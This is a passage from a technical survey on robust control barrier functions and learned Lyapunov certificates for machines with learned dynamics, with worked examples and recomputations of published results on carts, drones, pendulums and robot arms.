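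For the cart whose speed the controller sets directly, h is the distance to the wall in metres, M is 1 and α is 0.5 per second. If the actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.1 metres per second, the condition guarantees only that h ≥ −0.2, which allows the cart to go up to 20 centimetres past the wall.

If the error acts through the input, the controller can reduce the overshoot by pushing away from the boundary. It adds s(∇h·g)ᵀ to the input, for some s > 0. Write b for the size of ∇h·g. The push raises dh/dt by sb², a disturbance of size δ lowers it by at most bδ, and completing the square gives

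sb² − bδ ≥ −δ²/(4s).

The invariant set is now h ≥ −δ²/(4sα). For the cart, setting s = 0.05 cuts the overshoot to 10 centimetres. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this kind of construction to humanoid robots.

The engineer could also move the barrier inward, so that the larger set ends at the wall. This requires the ordinary condition to hold for h − Mε/α, which gives ∇h·φ ≥ −αh + Mε. The result is the robust condition with the largest gradient norm in place of the local one, so shifting the barrier is at least as restrictive as demanding the margin. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) makes the related point that an invariant set that includes negative barrier values shows robustness but does not by itself establish safety, and that a shifted barrier must be verified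 again at its new boundary.

### When the larger set gives no protection

In the running example, let h = 1 − x², α = 1 and ε = 0.3. On a set |x| ≤ r, the gradient of h has magnitude at most 2r, so the boundary of the larger set satisfies r² = 1 + 0.6r, which gives r ≈ 1.34. The formula seems to guarantee that the true state stays within |x| ≤ 1.34.

If the states beyond |x| = 1 are unsafe, that guarantee is useless even when it is true. A designer who wants to use the larger set has to check that it contains no unsafe states.

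It isn't true here either. The derivation assumes that the learned model satisfies the barrier condition throughout the larger set. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition, which requires an admissible input at every state of the larger set. In the example, full input satisfies the condition only up to x = 1. Under full input, a true trajectory that starts at x = 0.9 passes x = 1.34 while still moving outward at a speed of 0.64.

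Removing the input limit makes the condition satisfiable but invalidates the error bound. At x = 1.34 the filter now applies u = −1.64, where the model error is 0.36, above the bound of 0.3 that held only for |u| ≤ 1. If the controller keeps pushing outward, the true system settles at 1.46. The error in this example grows slowly outside the tested range, but a neural network's error can grow much faster outside its data.

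Mootz and colleagues describe a case where no margin is large enough. Their filters work on a compressed representation of the state, such as a network's summary of a camera image. Suppose safety depends on both x₁ and x₂, but the representation keeps only x₁, and x₂ grows exponentially without affecting x₁. The machine can then become arbitrarily unsafe even if the model of x₁ is perfect, with ε = 0. If the discarded part stays bounded, the guarantee still holds with a second margin for how much h can vary among states that share a representation.

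### The robust filter in the running example

With the margin, the filter's condition at x = 0.9 is

−1.8(0.9 + u) − 1.8(0.2 + 0.1|u|) ≥ −0.19, which means u ≤ −1.105.

The input limit rules this out, so the program has no solution. The margin isn't too conservative here, because the true system is the worst one in the uncertainty set and the filter with exact corrections required the same input.

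Infeasibility is a late warning, though. Once x reaches 0.75, the true state moves slowly outward even under full input, but the robust program still has a solution at every x up to 0.856.

The designer has to change the barrier function. Let h = 0.49 − x², whose safe set is |x| ≤ 0.7. With u = −1 and the worst error, the condition for positive x becomes

−2x(x − 0.7) + 0.49 − x² = (0.7 − x)(3x + 0.7) ≥ 0,

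which holds up to x = 0.7, and the negative side is symmetric. The safe set is 30 per cent narrower, but the filter now has a solution at every state in it, for every system in the uncertainty set.

### The shape of the uncertainty set

A constant or state-dependent bound on the model error changes only a number in the filter's program, which stays quadratic. Neither bound accounts for the error growing with the input, so both must assume the largest input.

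A box sets separate limits on the error in each entry of the drift and the gain. Because dh/dt is linear in the errors, the worst case lies at a corner of the box, and one linear constraint per corner is enough. A robot with six state variables and four inputs has 30 uncertain entries, so its box has about a billion corners. They don't have to be listed, because the worst case over a box is a sum of absolute values, which a quadratic program can handle with a few extra variables. For any other polytope, linear-programming duality replaces the list of corners with one extra variable per face, so the program stays quadratic.

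An ellipsoid suits statistical estimates, whose errors are correlated. In the running example, the smallest ellipse around the box allows errors up to √(0.08 + 0.02u²) at every admissible input u, slightly more than the box allows.

The engineer can also use the set of all systems consistent with the data. Take the three samples from the dictionary example, with a noise bound of 0.05 and readings that happen to be exact. Each sample confines the three unknown weights between two parallel planes, so the set is a polytope. Hu and colleagues' norm bound describes the same data more coarsely. With V = x²/2 and the controller u = −2x, the sets give these results:

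| Uncertainty set | Distances from 0 at which V must decrease |
|---|---|
| Constant bound of 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Box on drift and gain | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Smallest ellipse around the box | 0.295 to 0.684 |
| All systems consistent with the three samples | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Norm bound from the same samples | 0.44 to 0.54 |

Three noisy samples are less useful here than the error bounds the engineer started with. If the noise bound were 0.01, the consistent set would give 0.28 to 0.67. Unlike the original error bounds, the samples reveal the sign of the drift error, and they prove that V falls at every state from −0.95 up to 0. We can't use this with x²/2, because its sublevel sets are symmetric about 0, but we could with a Lyapunov function centred near 0.25.

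### Cone programs and when they have a solution

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learn the error in dh/dt by Gaussian-process regression. Their kernel respects the control-affine form, so the predicted error is linear in u, and its standard deviation is the length of a vector that is also linear in u. Demanding a margin of β standard deviations turns the barrier condition into

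‖Qu + r‖ ≤ wu + v.

The right side is the predicted value of dh/dt + αh, where w is the effect of the input and v is the rest. The left side is the margin, where Q comes from the uncertainty in the gain and r from the uncertainty in the drift. Finding the smallest input that satisfies this constraint is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that took 7.4 milliseconds per step to solve on a laptop.

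A linear constraint with w ≠ 0 always has a solution if the input is unlimited. The cone constraint may have none, because a larger input also brings more uncertainty. Castañeda and colleagues work out when a solution exists:

- If the smallest eigenvalue of QᵀQ − wᵀw is negative, there is always a solution. For a single input this means |w| > ‖Q‖, so the input's predicted effect grows faster than its uncertainty, and a large enough input works.
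- There is no solution if the estimate (v, w) lies less than β standard deviations from zero, as measured by its covariance matrix. The data then can't exclude a system on which h falls too fast and the input has no effect.
- If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, very large inputs make matters worse, and the safe inputs form a bounded set or none at all. A solution then exists if (v, w) is far enough from zero and wu + v ≥ 0 at the input that minimizes ‖Qu + r‖² − (wu + v)². The last requirement is needed because squaring the constraint loses the sign of its right-hand side.

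A zero eigenvalue needs a similar test. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the analysis to barriers whose first derivative doesn't contain the input.

All these conditions assume unlimited inputs. For the ellipse in the running example at x = 0.9, |w| is 1.8, well above ‖Q‖ at 0.25, so a solution exists. But it requires u ≤ −1.12, and the motor's input can't go below −1.

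The test case is a simulated car that follows another at a safe distance. The model assumes the car weighs 1,650 kilograms, half the true 3,300, and the filter based on this model lets the car get too close after about seven seconds. Castañeda and colleagues ran the robust filter repeatedly, stopping each run when the program had no solution and adding the new data. In their runs, this always happened before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter had a solution throughout and performed almost as well as one that used the true equations. A real car needs a backup controller for when the program has no solution, because it can't end the run as a simulation can.

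### The Bayesian version

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, start from a probability distribution over the drift and the gain and update it as the machine moves. At a given state and input, dh/dt + αh is then a Gaussian variable with a known mean and standard deviation. Requiring it to be at least ζ with probability p gives

mean − c(p) × standard deviation ≥ ζ,

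where c(p) is 1.64 for 95 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. This is again a cone constraint, and at 50 per cent it reduces to the ordinary linear one. If the program has no solution, Dhiman and colleagues suggest asking a human to take over or collecting more data.

The multiplier β in Castañeda and colleagues' theorem is far larger. It depends on the information gain, which measures how much the data could reveal about the function. Even with an information gain of only 1, the formula gives a β of at least 410 for 189 data points and 95 per cent confidence. A filter with a margin of 410 standard deviations would seldom have a solution. The larger multiplier gives a guarantee that holds at all states at once, for any function below a complexity limit. The smaller multiplier assumes that the true dynamics were drawn from the engineer's prior distribution, and its guarantee covers only one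 state at a time, so the chance that the condition holds at every step of a long run can be much lower than 95 per cent.

Dhiman and colleagues use the slack ζ to cover the time between updates, when the input stays fixed. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, they allow a waiting time of

τ = (1/K) ln(1 + Kζ / ((K + α)M‖dx/dt‖)).

The proof accounts for changes in the dynamics and in h but not in the gradient of h, so the formula is reliable only when h is linear. For example, with h = 1 − x², α = 1, and the learned model at x = 0.5 with u = 0, the slack is 0.25. The formula allows 0.188 time units, but the barrier condition fails after 0.144.

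### Learning a Lyapunov function with the margin included

Wei and colleagues include the margin in their training loss, which penalizes states outside the μ-ball where ∇V·φ + ‖∇V‖ε(x) isn't sufficiently negative. The loss also favours a large certified set. V and the controller are Lipschitz networks, whose layers keep the network's Lipschitz constant below a preset limit. In discrete time, that limit could serve directly as K_V.

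In their continuous-time setting, the main benefit is faster verification. The limit leads to explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, so the verifier can expand V around the centre of each box and bound the remainder. In six dimensions, increasing the precision tenfold multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by a million if the verifier uses only the Lipschitz constant, but by a thousand if it has a bound on the second derivatives.

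The systems are all simulated. The times below are for checking the decrease condition on a graphics card, with one hidden layer in V:

| System | State variables | Disturbance allowed | μ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque up to 0.4 N m | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | turning rate, 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order benchmark | 3 | 0.1 in one equation | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
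| Cart-pole | 4 | accelerations up to 0.0104 | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | horizontal acceleration, 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force, 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

The certified set fills 72 per cent of the pendulum's state space, compared with 29 per cent for Chang and colleagues' method and 23 per cent for a linear-quadratic regulator. On the cart-pole it fills 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent for the regulator. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems.

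The verifier also accepts a result once its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the three largest systems, the decrease required near the μ-ball is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so a run that stopped because of this rule would not strictly prove that V decreases there.

These proofs cover known equations with small disturbances, and the allowed disturbance is tiny for the larger systems. For the quadrotor, it is 0.03 per cent of gravity and affects only one of six equations. A learned model would have to be that accurate at every state and input. Under the covering bound, establishing an error of 0.003 on a cube of side 2 in eight dimensions takes more than 10²³ samples, even with K_f + K_φ = 1. Wei and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify an unknown system, and that the guarantee is only as strong as the error bound the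 user supplies.

### A filter that tracked better without its margin

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) adds a learned torque correction to a classical adaptive controller for a simulated two-joint robot arm. A filter enforces dV/dt ≤ −αV for a learned Lyapunov function V. The robust version of the filter adds a constant margin equal to the maximum size of V's gradient times the maximum error in the learned drift. The input gain is known from the arm's mass matrix.

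With a payload of 0.4 kilograms, the classical controller's tracking error was 0.417 radians. The full method without a margin reduced the error by 41 per cent, to 0.247, but with a margin of 0.5 the error was 0.443, 6 per cent worse than the classical controller's. With five times the friction, the method's error was 24 per cent lower than the classical controller's without the margin and 13 per cent higher with it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini conclude that the margin should be turned off or should adapt during operation.

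The comparison provides little evidence about safety, because it measures tracking error, which the margin isn't meant to limit, and uses a 0.4-kilogram payload, at which the method works best. In a separate evaluation with neither the margin nor a payload, the error was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller. The margin of 0.5 doesn't come from an error bound either. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that the gradient of V could be as large as 600, in which case the margin covers a drift error of only 0.0008.

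A constant margin is also impossible to satisfy at the target, where V and its gradient are zero and the filter's condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.5 for any torque. Close to the target, the condition requires enormous torques because the correction is the amount by which the condition is violated divided by a nearly zero gradient. This probably explains part of the poor tracking. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by using the local gradient ‖∇V(x)‖ in the margin. On a simulated arm with seven joints, where the program estimated the margin during operation, the error was 0.165 radians, close to the 0.162 of a controller that used the exact model.

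### The error as an extra input to the verifier

A verifier can also handle the model error directly. Li and colleagues define a computation graph with any number of input nodes, each with its own range. The engineer adds a node e for the error, with range −ε to ε in each coordinate, and uses the verifier to prove the inequality for φ(x, π(x)) + e at every x and e. Errors in the gain get separate nodes, which the graph multiplies by the controller's output.

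In discrete time, checking the decrease condition for every allowed error e avoids the conservatism of the Lipschitz constant. With V = x²/2 and steps of 0.1, the verifier has to show that (0.9x + e)² < x² for every |e| ≤ 0.03, which is true for |x| > 0.3. With the margin K_V ε and the same V, the condition held only for |x| > 0.47. The search space is larger, however, because a model with six state variables and an error in each equation has 12 inputs.

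There is less to gain in continuous time, because the error enters dV/dt linearly. The worst case is therefore at a corner of the error's range, and the engineer can write it into the graph as Σ|∂V/∂xᵢ|εᵢ without adding any inputs. Wei and colleagues give the same advice for uncertain physical parameters such as a mass. If the dynamics are linear in the parameter, the verifier needs to check only the corners of the parameter's range. Otherwise, it has to split that range as well as the state space.

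## Training the dynamics and the certificate together

The robust conditions treat the learned model as fixed. If no certificate satisfies them, the real system may lack the property, or the model may be too inaccurate for a proof. Retraining V fixes neither problem, so some methods also adjust the model while searching for a certificate.

### Three arrangements

The simplest approach is to fit the model, freeze it, and then certify it. Vamsi and colleagues trained the parts of their racing-car filter in sequence, partly so that the training objectives would not conflict.

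The engineer can also alternate between collecting new measurements where the certificate fails and refitting the model. This puts the measurements where they are most useful, because a certificate tolerates more model error at some states than at others. In the running example, with V = x²/2 and u = −2x cut off at ±1, V still decreases at |x| = 0.5 as long as the model error is below 0.5, but at |x| = 0.9 the error must be below 0.1. Extra measurements are of little use near 0.5 compared with those near 0.9, which help the engineer determine whether the certified set can extend that far.

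The drawback is that a state where the certificate fails has not been shown to be safe to visit. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) requires a safety certificate for a state before the machine explores it. *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (Singh, Richards and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that gradually enlarges the region of attraction while updating a Gaussian-process model. Alternation can also be slow. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews schemes that repeatedly compute the worst input for some property, apply it and refine the estimate. It reports that these schemes need many experiments and that the suggested inputs may be unsafe.

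The remaining arrangement is a single loss for the model and the certificate:

(average squared error of φ on the data) + λ × (average of max(0, ∇V·φ + κV) over sampled states).

The weight λ sets how much the certificate matters. Training can shrink the second term by adapting V to the model. It can also do so by turning the model's velocity φ inward, even if no measurement supports the change. Pauli and Barreau avoid this problem because their dynamics are known, so training can change only V and the controller.

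Unlike hard projection, a penalty doesn't guarantee that even the learned model has the property. Sivaranjani and colleagues note that penalties need tuning and that the property has to be verified after training.

### A joint loss for stable systems

Jena, Li and Xie (2025), in *LILAD*, use a joint loss for discrete-time systems with varying parameters, such as pendulums of different lengths. One transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads a few recorded transitions from the system at hand and predicts the next state. A second transformer computes V. Training updates one network while the other is frozen, then swaps them. This differs from the alternation above because no new data arrive between updates, and the model's loss still contains the penalty

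λ max(0, V(predicted next state) − βV(x)), with β < 1.

Jena and colleagues assume that every system is globally exponentially stable, and all five of their test systems are stable. On the pendulum, their transformer had a mean absolute error of 0.004, compared with 0.018 for a similar transformer trained without the Lyapunov function. On a model of heat spreading over a grid of 100 points, the error was 0.060, compared with 6.354. On a group of connected microgrids, both had an error of 0.005.

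These gains come partly from a step after training, in which the program multiplies any predicted next state that violates the Lyapunov condition by a factor γ below 1, chosen so that the condition just holds. Like hard projection, this scaling would make even a perfect model of an unstable system look stable.

### Contraction as a regularizer

A drone gives better evidence for joint training because Singh and colleagues assume only that it is stabilizable, meaning that some controller can make it follow any trajectory the model generates.

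Their certificate is a contraction metric, a positive definite matrix M(x) that defines the squared distance between two neighbouring trajectories as δᵀM(x)δ, where δ is the small displacement between them. With B the input gain and ρ a chosen rate, they require

d(δᵀMδ)/dt ≤ −2ρ δᵀMδ whenever δᵀMB = 0.

If δᵀMB is not zero, a change of input can shrink the distance directly. The condition therefore restricts the model only in directions where the input has no immediate effect. Training alternates between fitting the dynamics and searching for M, and it allows violations of the condition but penalizes them. The condition applies at sampled states and needs no measured derivatives, so the method can add random states without any drone flights.

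In simulation, they compared three models of a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs. All three used the same functions as building blocks. Ridge regression, the standard remedy for scarce data, adds a penalty on large weights to the least-squares fit. The table gives the average error on 2,000 held-out samples:

| Training samples | Nearly plain least squares | Ridge regression | Contraction-based |
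|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

Singh and colleagues then used each model to plan flights from 120 starting states and to design the tracking controller. With 100 training samples, the least-squares and ridge models produced many unstable flights, while the drone tracked every flight planned with the contraction-based model. The least-squares model still produced unstable flights with 500 and 1,000 samples, even though it had the lowest held-out error at every sample size, so a low average error isn't enough to make a model suitable for control.

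They repeated the comparison on a physical quadrotor flying a figure of eight, with models trained on 150 samples. The quadrotor crashed with the ridge model, but with the contraction-based model it completed the 30-second flight, grazing the floor once. Over the first 14 seconds, the root-mean-square position error was 0.21 metres with the contraction-based model and 0.43 metres with the ridge model. With 1,000 training samples, the contraction-based model no longer had an advantage, with an error of 0.165 metres compared with 0.148 for the ridge model.

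On the hardware data, the held-out error of the contraction-based model rose from 4.558 to 4.726 during training, as the violations disappeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that noise in the measured derivatives may have caused the increase, which they regard as a small sacrifice for better flight.

A quadrotor is stabilizable in practice, so the assumption was reasonable. For systems that are not stabilizable, Singh and colleagues warn of "adverse bias effects". Their metric isn't a finished certificate, because the conditions still failed at up to 1 per cent of held-out states in simulation. The condition also ignores input limits. In the running example, the input acts directly on the only state variable, so the condition never restricts the model, even though no admissible input can hold the true system above 0.7.

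### How the penalty can hide instability

Consider a system with no input whose true dynamics are dx/dt = 0.1x. The learned model is dx/dt = âx, V is x², and the certificate requires dV/dt ≤ −0.2x². Along the model, dV/dt = 2âx², so the violation is x² max(0, 2â + 0.2). The squared model error is x²(â − 0.1)². The factor x² appears in both terms, so with noise-free data and the same samples for both averages, training minimizes

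(â − 0.1)² + λ max(0, 2â + 0.2).

While the violation is positive, the derivative is 2(â − 0.1) + 2λ, which is zero at â = 0.1 − λ, so the estimate falls steadily as λ grows. At λ = 0.1 the estimate is zero and the modeled state does not change. At λ = 0.2 the estimate reaches −0.1, where the violation is zero, and larger values of λ leave it there.

The true system is unstable, but the certificate passes. As with hard projection, a verifier would not detect the mistake. More data would not help either, because the minimum of the loss would stay the same. If training could not change the dynamics, the violation would stay at 0.4x² and expose the problem.

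The same penalty helps when the assumption behind it is true. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −0.15x, and a few noisy samples give â = −0.05. A large enough λ moves the estimate to −0.1, which halves the error. If the data already give an estimate below −0.1, the penalty is zero.

The engineer should therefore penalize only violations of a property that the real system is known to have. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) imposes stability on the closed loop instead of on the machine alone, which may be unstable. That is reasonable if the data were collected under a controller known to stabilize the machine. Jimenez Rodriguez also trains neural differential equations on certificate penalties, in some cases to classify images. The equations that classify images don't describe a physical system, so the penalty can't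 misrepresent one.

### When the proof remains sound

The robust condition catches the false certificate. The error of the final model is 0.2|x| and the gradient of V has size 2|x|, so the condition requires

−0.2x² + 2|x| × 0.2|x| = 0.2x² < 0,

which is false for every x ≠ 0. The left-hand side is exactly the rate at which V rises along the true system.

The proof behind the robust condition requires an inequality for the learned model and a bound on the model's error, but it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Joint training therefore preserves soundness if the error bound holds for the final model on the whole region.

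Using a bound computed for an earlier model can invalidate the proof. Suppose the engineer first fits the data without the penalty, gets â = 0.1, and computes the covering bound on |x| ≤ 1 with samples at most 0.01 from any state. The error at the samples is zero and both Lipschitz constants are 0.1, so the bound is 0.002. If the engineer then trains with the penalty but keeps this bound, the robust condition appears to hold wherever |x| exceeds 0.02. The covering bound for the final model is about 0.2, and with that bound the condition fails everywhere in the region.

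The training loss cannot serve as an error bound. If the training states are spread evenly over |x| ≤ 0.1, the final model's root-mean-square error there is 0.012. An engineer who used that figure as the error bound on |x| ≤ 1 would conclude that V decreases wherever |x| exceeds 0.12. A statistical bound from a test set is also unreliable if the engineer used the same set to choose λ or to decide when to stop training.

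The penalty itself can include the measured error. For any model φ,

∇V·φ + ‖∇V‖ ‖f − φ‖ ≥ ∇V·f,

with equality when φ = f. For a fixed V, moving the model away from the truth can therefore never reduce this version of the penalty below its value at the truth. In the example, the expression inside the maximum becomes 2â + 0.2 + 2|â − 0.1|, which is 0.4 for every â up to 0.1 and larger beyond. The best estimate is then 0.1 for every λ, and the remaining violation reveals that the certificate is wrong. This works only at states with measured derivatives, so the engineer still needs an error bound for the states between them.

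### Checking for bias

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how much a certificate penalty distorts a learned model. Sivaranjani and colleagues list the trade-off between such constraints and accuracy as an open problem, and Jena and colleagues tested no unstable systems. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) measures a related effect, in which the bias comes from a model that is too simple. In one simulated case, averaged over 2,500 datasets, a controller based on repeated one-step predictions left the true system unstable, while one based on direct multi-step predictions stabilized it.

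To look for the bias, an engineer can train the model with several values of λ, including zero, and compare the errors on held-out data. In the example, the error grows as λ|x| until λ reaches 0.2. All other regularization must stay the same, because in Singh and colleagues' simulations the ridge penalty alone raised the held-out error from 0.072 to 0.380. A rising error suggests that the data contradict the certificate, but a steady average error doesn't rule this out, because a neural model can bend inward in one small part of the region and fit the data everywhere else. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) adds that a low prediction error does not guarantee that a compressed state retains the unstable directions a controller needs.

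A more specific test looks at the error along the gradient of V,

∇V·(measured dx/dt − φ) / ‖∇V‖.

Errors unrelated to the certificate should be positive about as often as negative. If the penalty has distorted the model, the errors will be mostly positive where the penalty was active, because the real system moves towards higher V than the model predicts. In the example, the error is 0.2|x| at every state. Noise can hide a small shift at a single state, but averaging many readings can reveal it. If independent readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.01, so a shift of 0.02 is just becoming detectable.

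The engineer should also measure the true derivative at states where the certificate is tight, meaning the model barely satisfies the inequality. The penalty stops acting once the inequality holds, so the certificate tends to be tight at the states where the penalty changed the model, as with â = −0.1 in the example. A random test set may contain few tight states. If the tight states lie near the edge of the safe set, the engineer needs a backup controller that can bring the machine back.

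Recorded motion can also be used to test the certificate without the model. In the example, V rises by 2 per cent in 0.1 units of time, while the model predicts a fall of 2 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) develops a monitor for random systems with unknown dynamics. The monitor gathers statistical evidence against a learned barrier function while the system runs, so it can only detect violations at states the system visits.

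## Three published certificates for unknown systems, recomputed

Three papers use recorded data to produce a certificate for a system whose equations the method does not receive. The first paper's method uses a known Lipschitz constant instead, and the other two use a complete list of the functions in the dynamics. All three papers include enough numbers for a reader to repeat much of the arithmetic.

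### A Lipschitz constant and a path-following unicycle

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues trained one network to predict dx/dt, then trained V and a controller on that learned model. dReal searched for states where V ≤ 0 or where dV/dt along the model was above −β. For the result to carry over to the true system, the margin β has to exceed the largest gradient of V times the covering bound on the model error:

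β > max‖∇V‖ × [(K_f + K_φ)δ + α].

One test system is a unicycle that follows a path. Its two state variables are the distance from the path and the error in heading, and its controller's output lies between −5 and 5. The paper reports K_f < 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007, a largest gradient of 4.43 and β = 0.1. Then

(45 + 108) × 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223, and 4.43 × 0.0223 = 0.099.

The margin is only slightly larger than needed because the algorithm updates β after each round of training. The same calculation gives 0.016 against a margin of 0.02 for a Van der Pol oscillator, and 0.0196 against 0.02 for a pendulum.

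The doubtful number is δ, the largest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample. The certificate covers a disc of radius 0.8 in the state space. A grid over that disc and inputs from −5 to 5 needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ points to reach δ = 0.0001, which would take about 400 years to record at 1,000 samples a second. The paper gives no sample count for the unicycle, and its appendix doesn't explain how δ was set. The paper states only that α came from a dataset much larger than the training set, drawn uniformly over states and inputs. If that dataset had 9 million points, as for the oscillator, even a perfect grid would have δ = 0.011, and β would have to be 7.7.

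Sampling only the inputs that the controller produces would remove a dimension and cut the number of samples to about 10⁸, or 28 hours of recording. But the input would then vary with the state, so the Lipschitz constants would have to include the controller's slope. The margin allows K_f + K_φ to grow by only 1.8 per cent, and even a controller with a small slope would increase the sum by more than that.

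The oscillator has no input, so its numbers are more plausible. A grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points on its square has a spacing of 0.001. The paper's δ of 0.0005 is half that spacing, but the centre of a grid cell is 0.0007 from the nearest point. With δ set to 0.0007, the product is 0.018, still below 0.02. If the 9 million points were random instead, the largest gap would be about 0.0024 and the product about 0.037, which is too large.

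The solver has to leave out a ball around the target because the margin is constant. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) warns that such an unchecked region can let a controller pass the verifier and still fail to stabilize the system. For the ball, Zhou and colleagues assume that the true system's linearisation is known and that a linear controller designed from it stabilizes the ball and a sublevel set of V around it. An engineer may well have a good linear model near the operating point, but the learned controller would have to stabilize the same states.

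The size of the ball is also unclear. The theorem uses ε = 0.1 as a bound on the distance from the target, but the solver formula uses it as a bound on the squared distance. Read literally, the formula leaves out a ball of radius √0.1 ≈ 0.32, which is 40 per cent of the radius of the whole region.

Whatever the sample count, V decreases outside the ball along every system that stays within 0.1/4.43 = 0.0226 of the learned model. Whether the true unicycle is one of these systems depends on K_f, which came from the true equations, and on a sample set that the paper doesn't describe.

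### A dictionary and exact data

Hu and colleagues assume a dictionary that contains every function in the true dynamics, so a few exact samples determine the weights. They also assume that the engineer knows an equilibrium and the input that holds the system there.

Their first example is the Lorenz system with an input:

dx₁/dt = 10(x₂ − x₁)
dx₂/dt = 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ + u
dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃

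They drew 300 samples, although six independent ones would have been enough for a dictionary of six functions. dReal checked all states with coordinates between −1 and 1 except those in the exclusion ball, which a separate local calculation covers.

Hu and colleagues report an eigenvalue of −2.6667 for the slowest direction, which is easy to check by hand. Close to the target, the product x₁x₂ is negligible, so x₃ decays at the rate 8/3 under any controller, and the linearised closed loop must have −8/3 as an eigenvalue.

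The example doesn't need neural networks, however. With V = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) and u = −38x₁, the cross terms cancel, leaving

dV/dt = −10x₁² − x₂² − (8/3)x₃².

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so the system converges from every starting state. The box that dReal checked is also small compared with the chaotic motion, which mostly circles two other equilibria near (±8.5, ±8.5, 27). The example therefore tests whether the steps of the method work together, but not whether the method can solve a problem that simpler methods can't.

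The second example is a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. The state variables are the magnetic flux in the coil, the gap below the magnet and the ball's momentum. Hu and colleagues used 50 samples and a dictionary of six functions. The verified region extends 1.5 millimetres on either side of a 7-millimetre gap, and the controller may change the voltage by up to 2 volts from its holding value.

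Here the assumption of a known equilibrium matters more. Hu and colleagues compute the holding values, a flux of 0.0103 and a voltage of 2.84, from the ball's mass and the coil's properties, but the method is supposed to work without these constants. They measure all variables relative to the holding values, and the dictionary has no constant term. If the assumed holding voltage were 0.1 volts too low, the flux equation would contain a constant of −0.1 that no choice of weights could represent. An engineer could find the right voltage by experiment, or add a constant to the dictionary and solve for the equilibrium afterwards.

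### The same dictionary with noisy data

With noisy measurements, the fitted weights are X₁Z₀†, and the model error is at most Δ‖Z₀†Z(x, u)‖, where Δ limits the size of the noise matrix as a whole. The error can then change dV/dt by at most pq, where

p = Δ‖∇V(x)‖ and q = ‖Z₀†Z(x, π(x))‖.

For any a > 0, the product 2pq is at most ap² + q²/a. It is therefore enough to prove that

2∇V·X₁Z₀†Z + ap² + q²/a < 0

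at every state except the target. Training adjusts a along with the networks.

The best choice at a given state is a = q/p, which makes the two extra terms add up to 2pq. Hu and colleagues use one value of a for all states, so the condition is stricter than necessary at most of them. Where a is four times too large or too small, the extra terms add up to 2.1 times as much as necessary. Giving the solver 2pq directly would avoid this, but the formula would then contain square roots.

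The theorem guarantees convergence to the target itself, even with noisy data. Every dictionary function is zero at the known equilibrium, so the model error is zero there too.

The test case is a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with 50 samples and noise of up to 0.01 in each derivative. The verified box includes angles up to 3.14 radians on either side, almost a full circle, and speeds up to 2 radians per second. The bound on the noise matrix is Δ = √(2 × 50) × 0.01 = 0.1. With four functions in the dictionary and the usual pseudoinverse, the average of q² over the 50 samples is exactly 4/50. A typical bound on the model error is therefore 0.1 × √(4/50) = 0.028, about three times the maximum noise in each derivative. This is small compared with the acceleration due to gravity, which reaches 4.9 radians per second squared for this pendulum.

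For this pendulum, K_f is about 5.5. Even if the network were no steeper than that and fitted every sample exactly, getting the covering bound down to the same 0.028 would take about 4 billion noise-free samples from the region where Hu and colleagues drew 50.

With 1,000 samples, the typical error bound is still 0.028, although Hu and colleagues found that the radius allowed by the local calculation shrank as they added samples.

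For 50 samples, dReal verified the robust condition outside a ball of radius 0.05 in scaled coordinates. The local calculation, which again relies on sampled curvatures, allowed a radius of 0.2118.

### Barriers that may rise for a few steps

The third paper is about safety. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a barrier function B that is at most zero on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set. In discrete time, an ordinary barrier function of this kind must not rise at any step. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) traces the relaxed version to k-induction, a method for verifying hardware and software. The user chooses a number of steps k and an allowed rise r, and the conditions become:

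- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state, and B(x) > (k − 1)r at every unsafe state.
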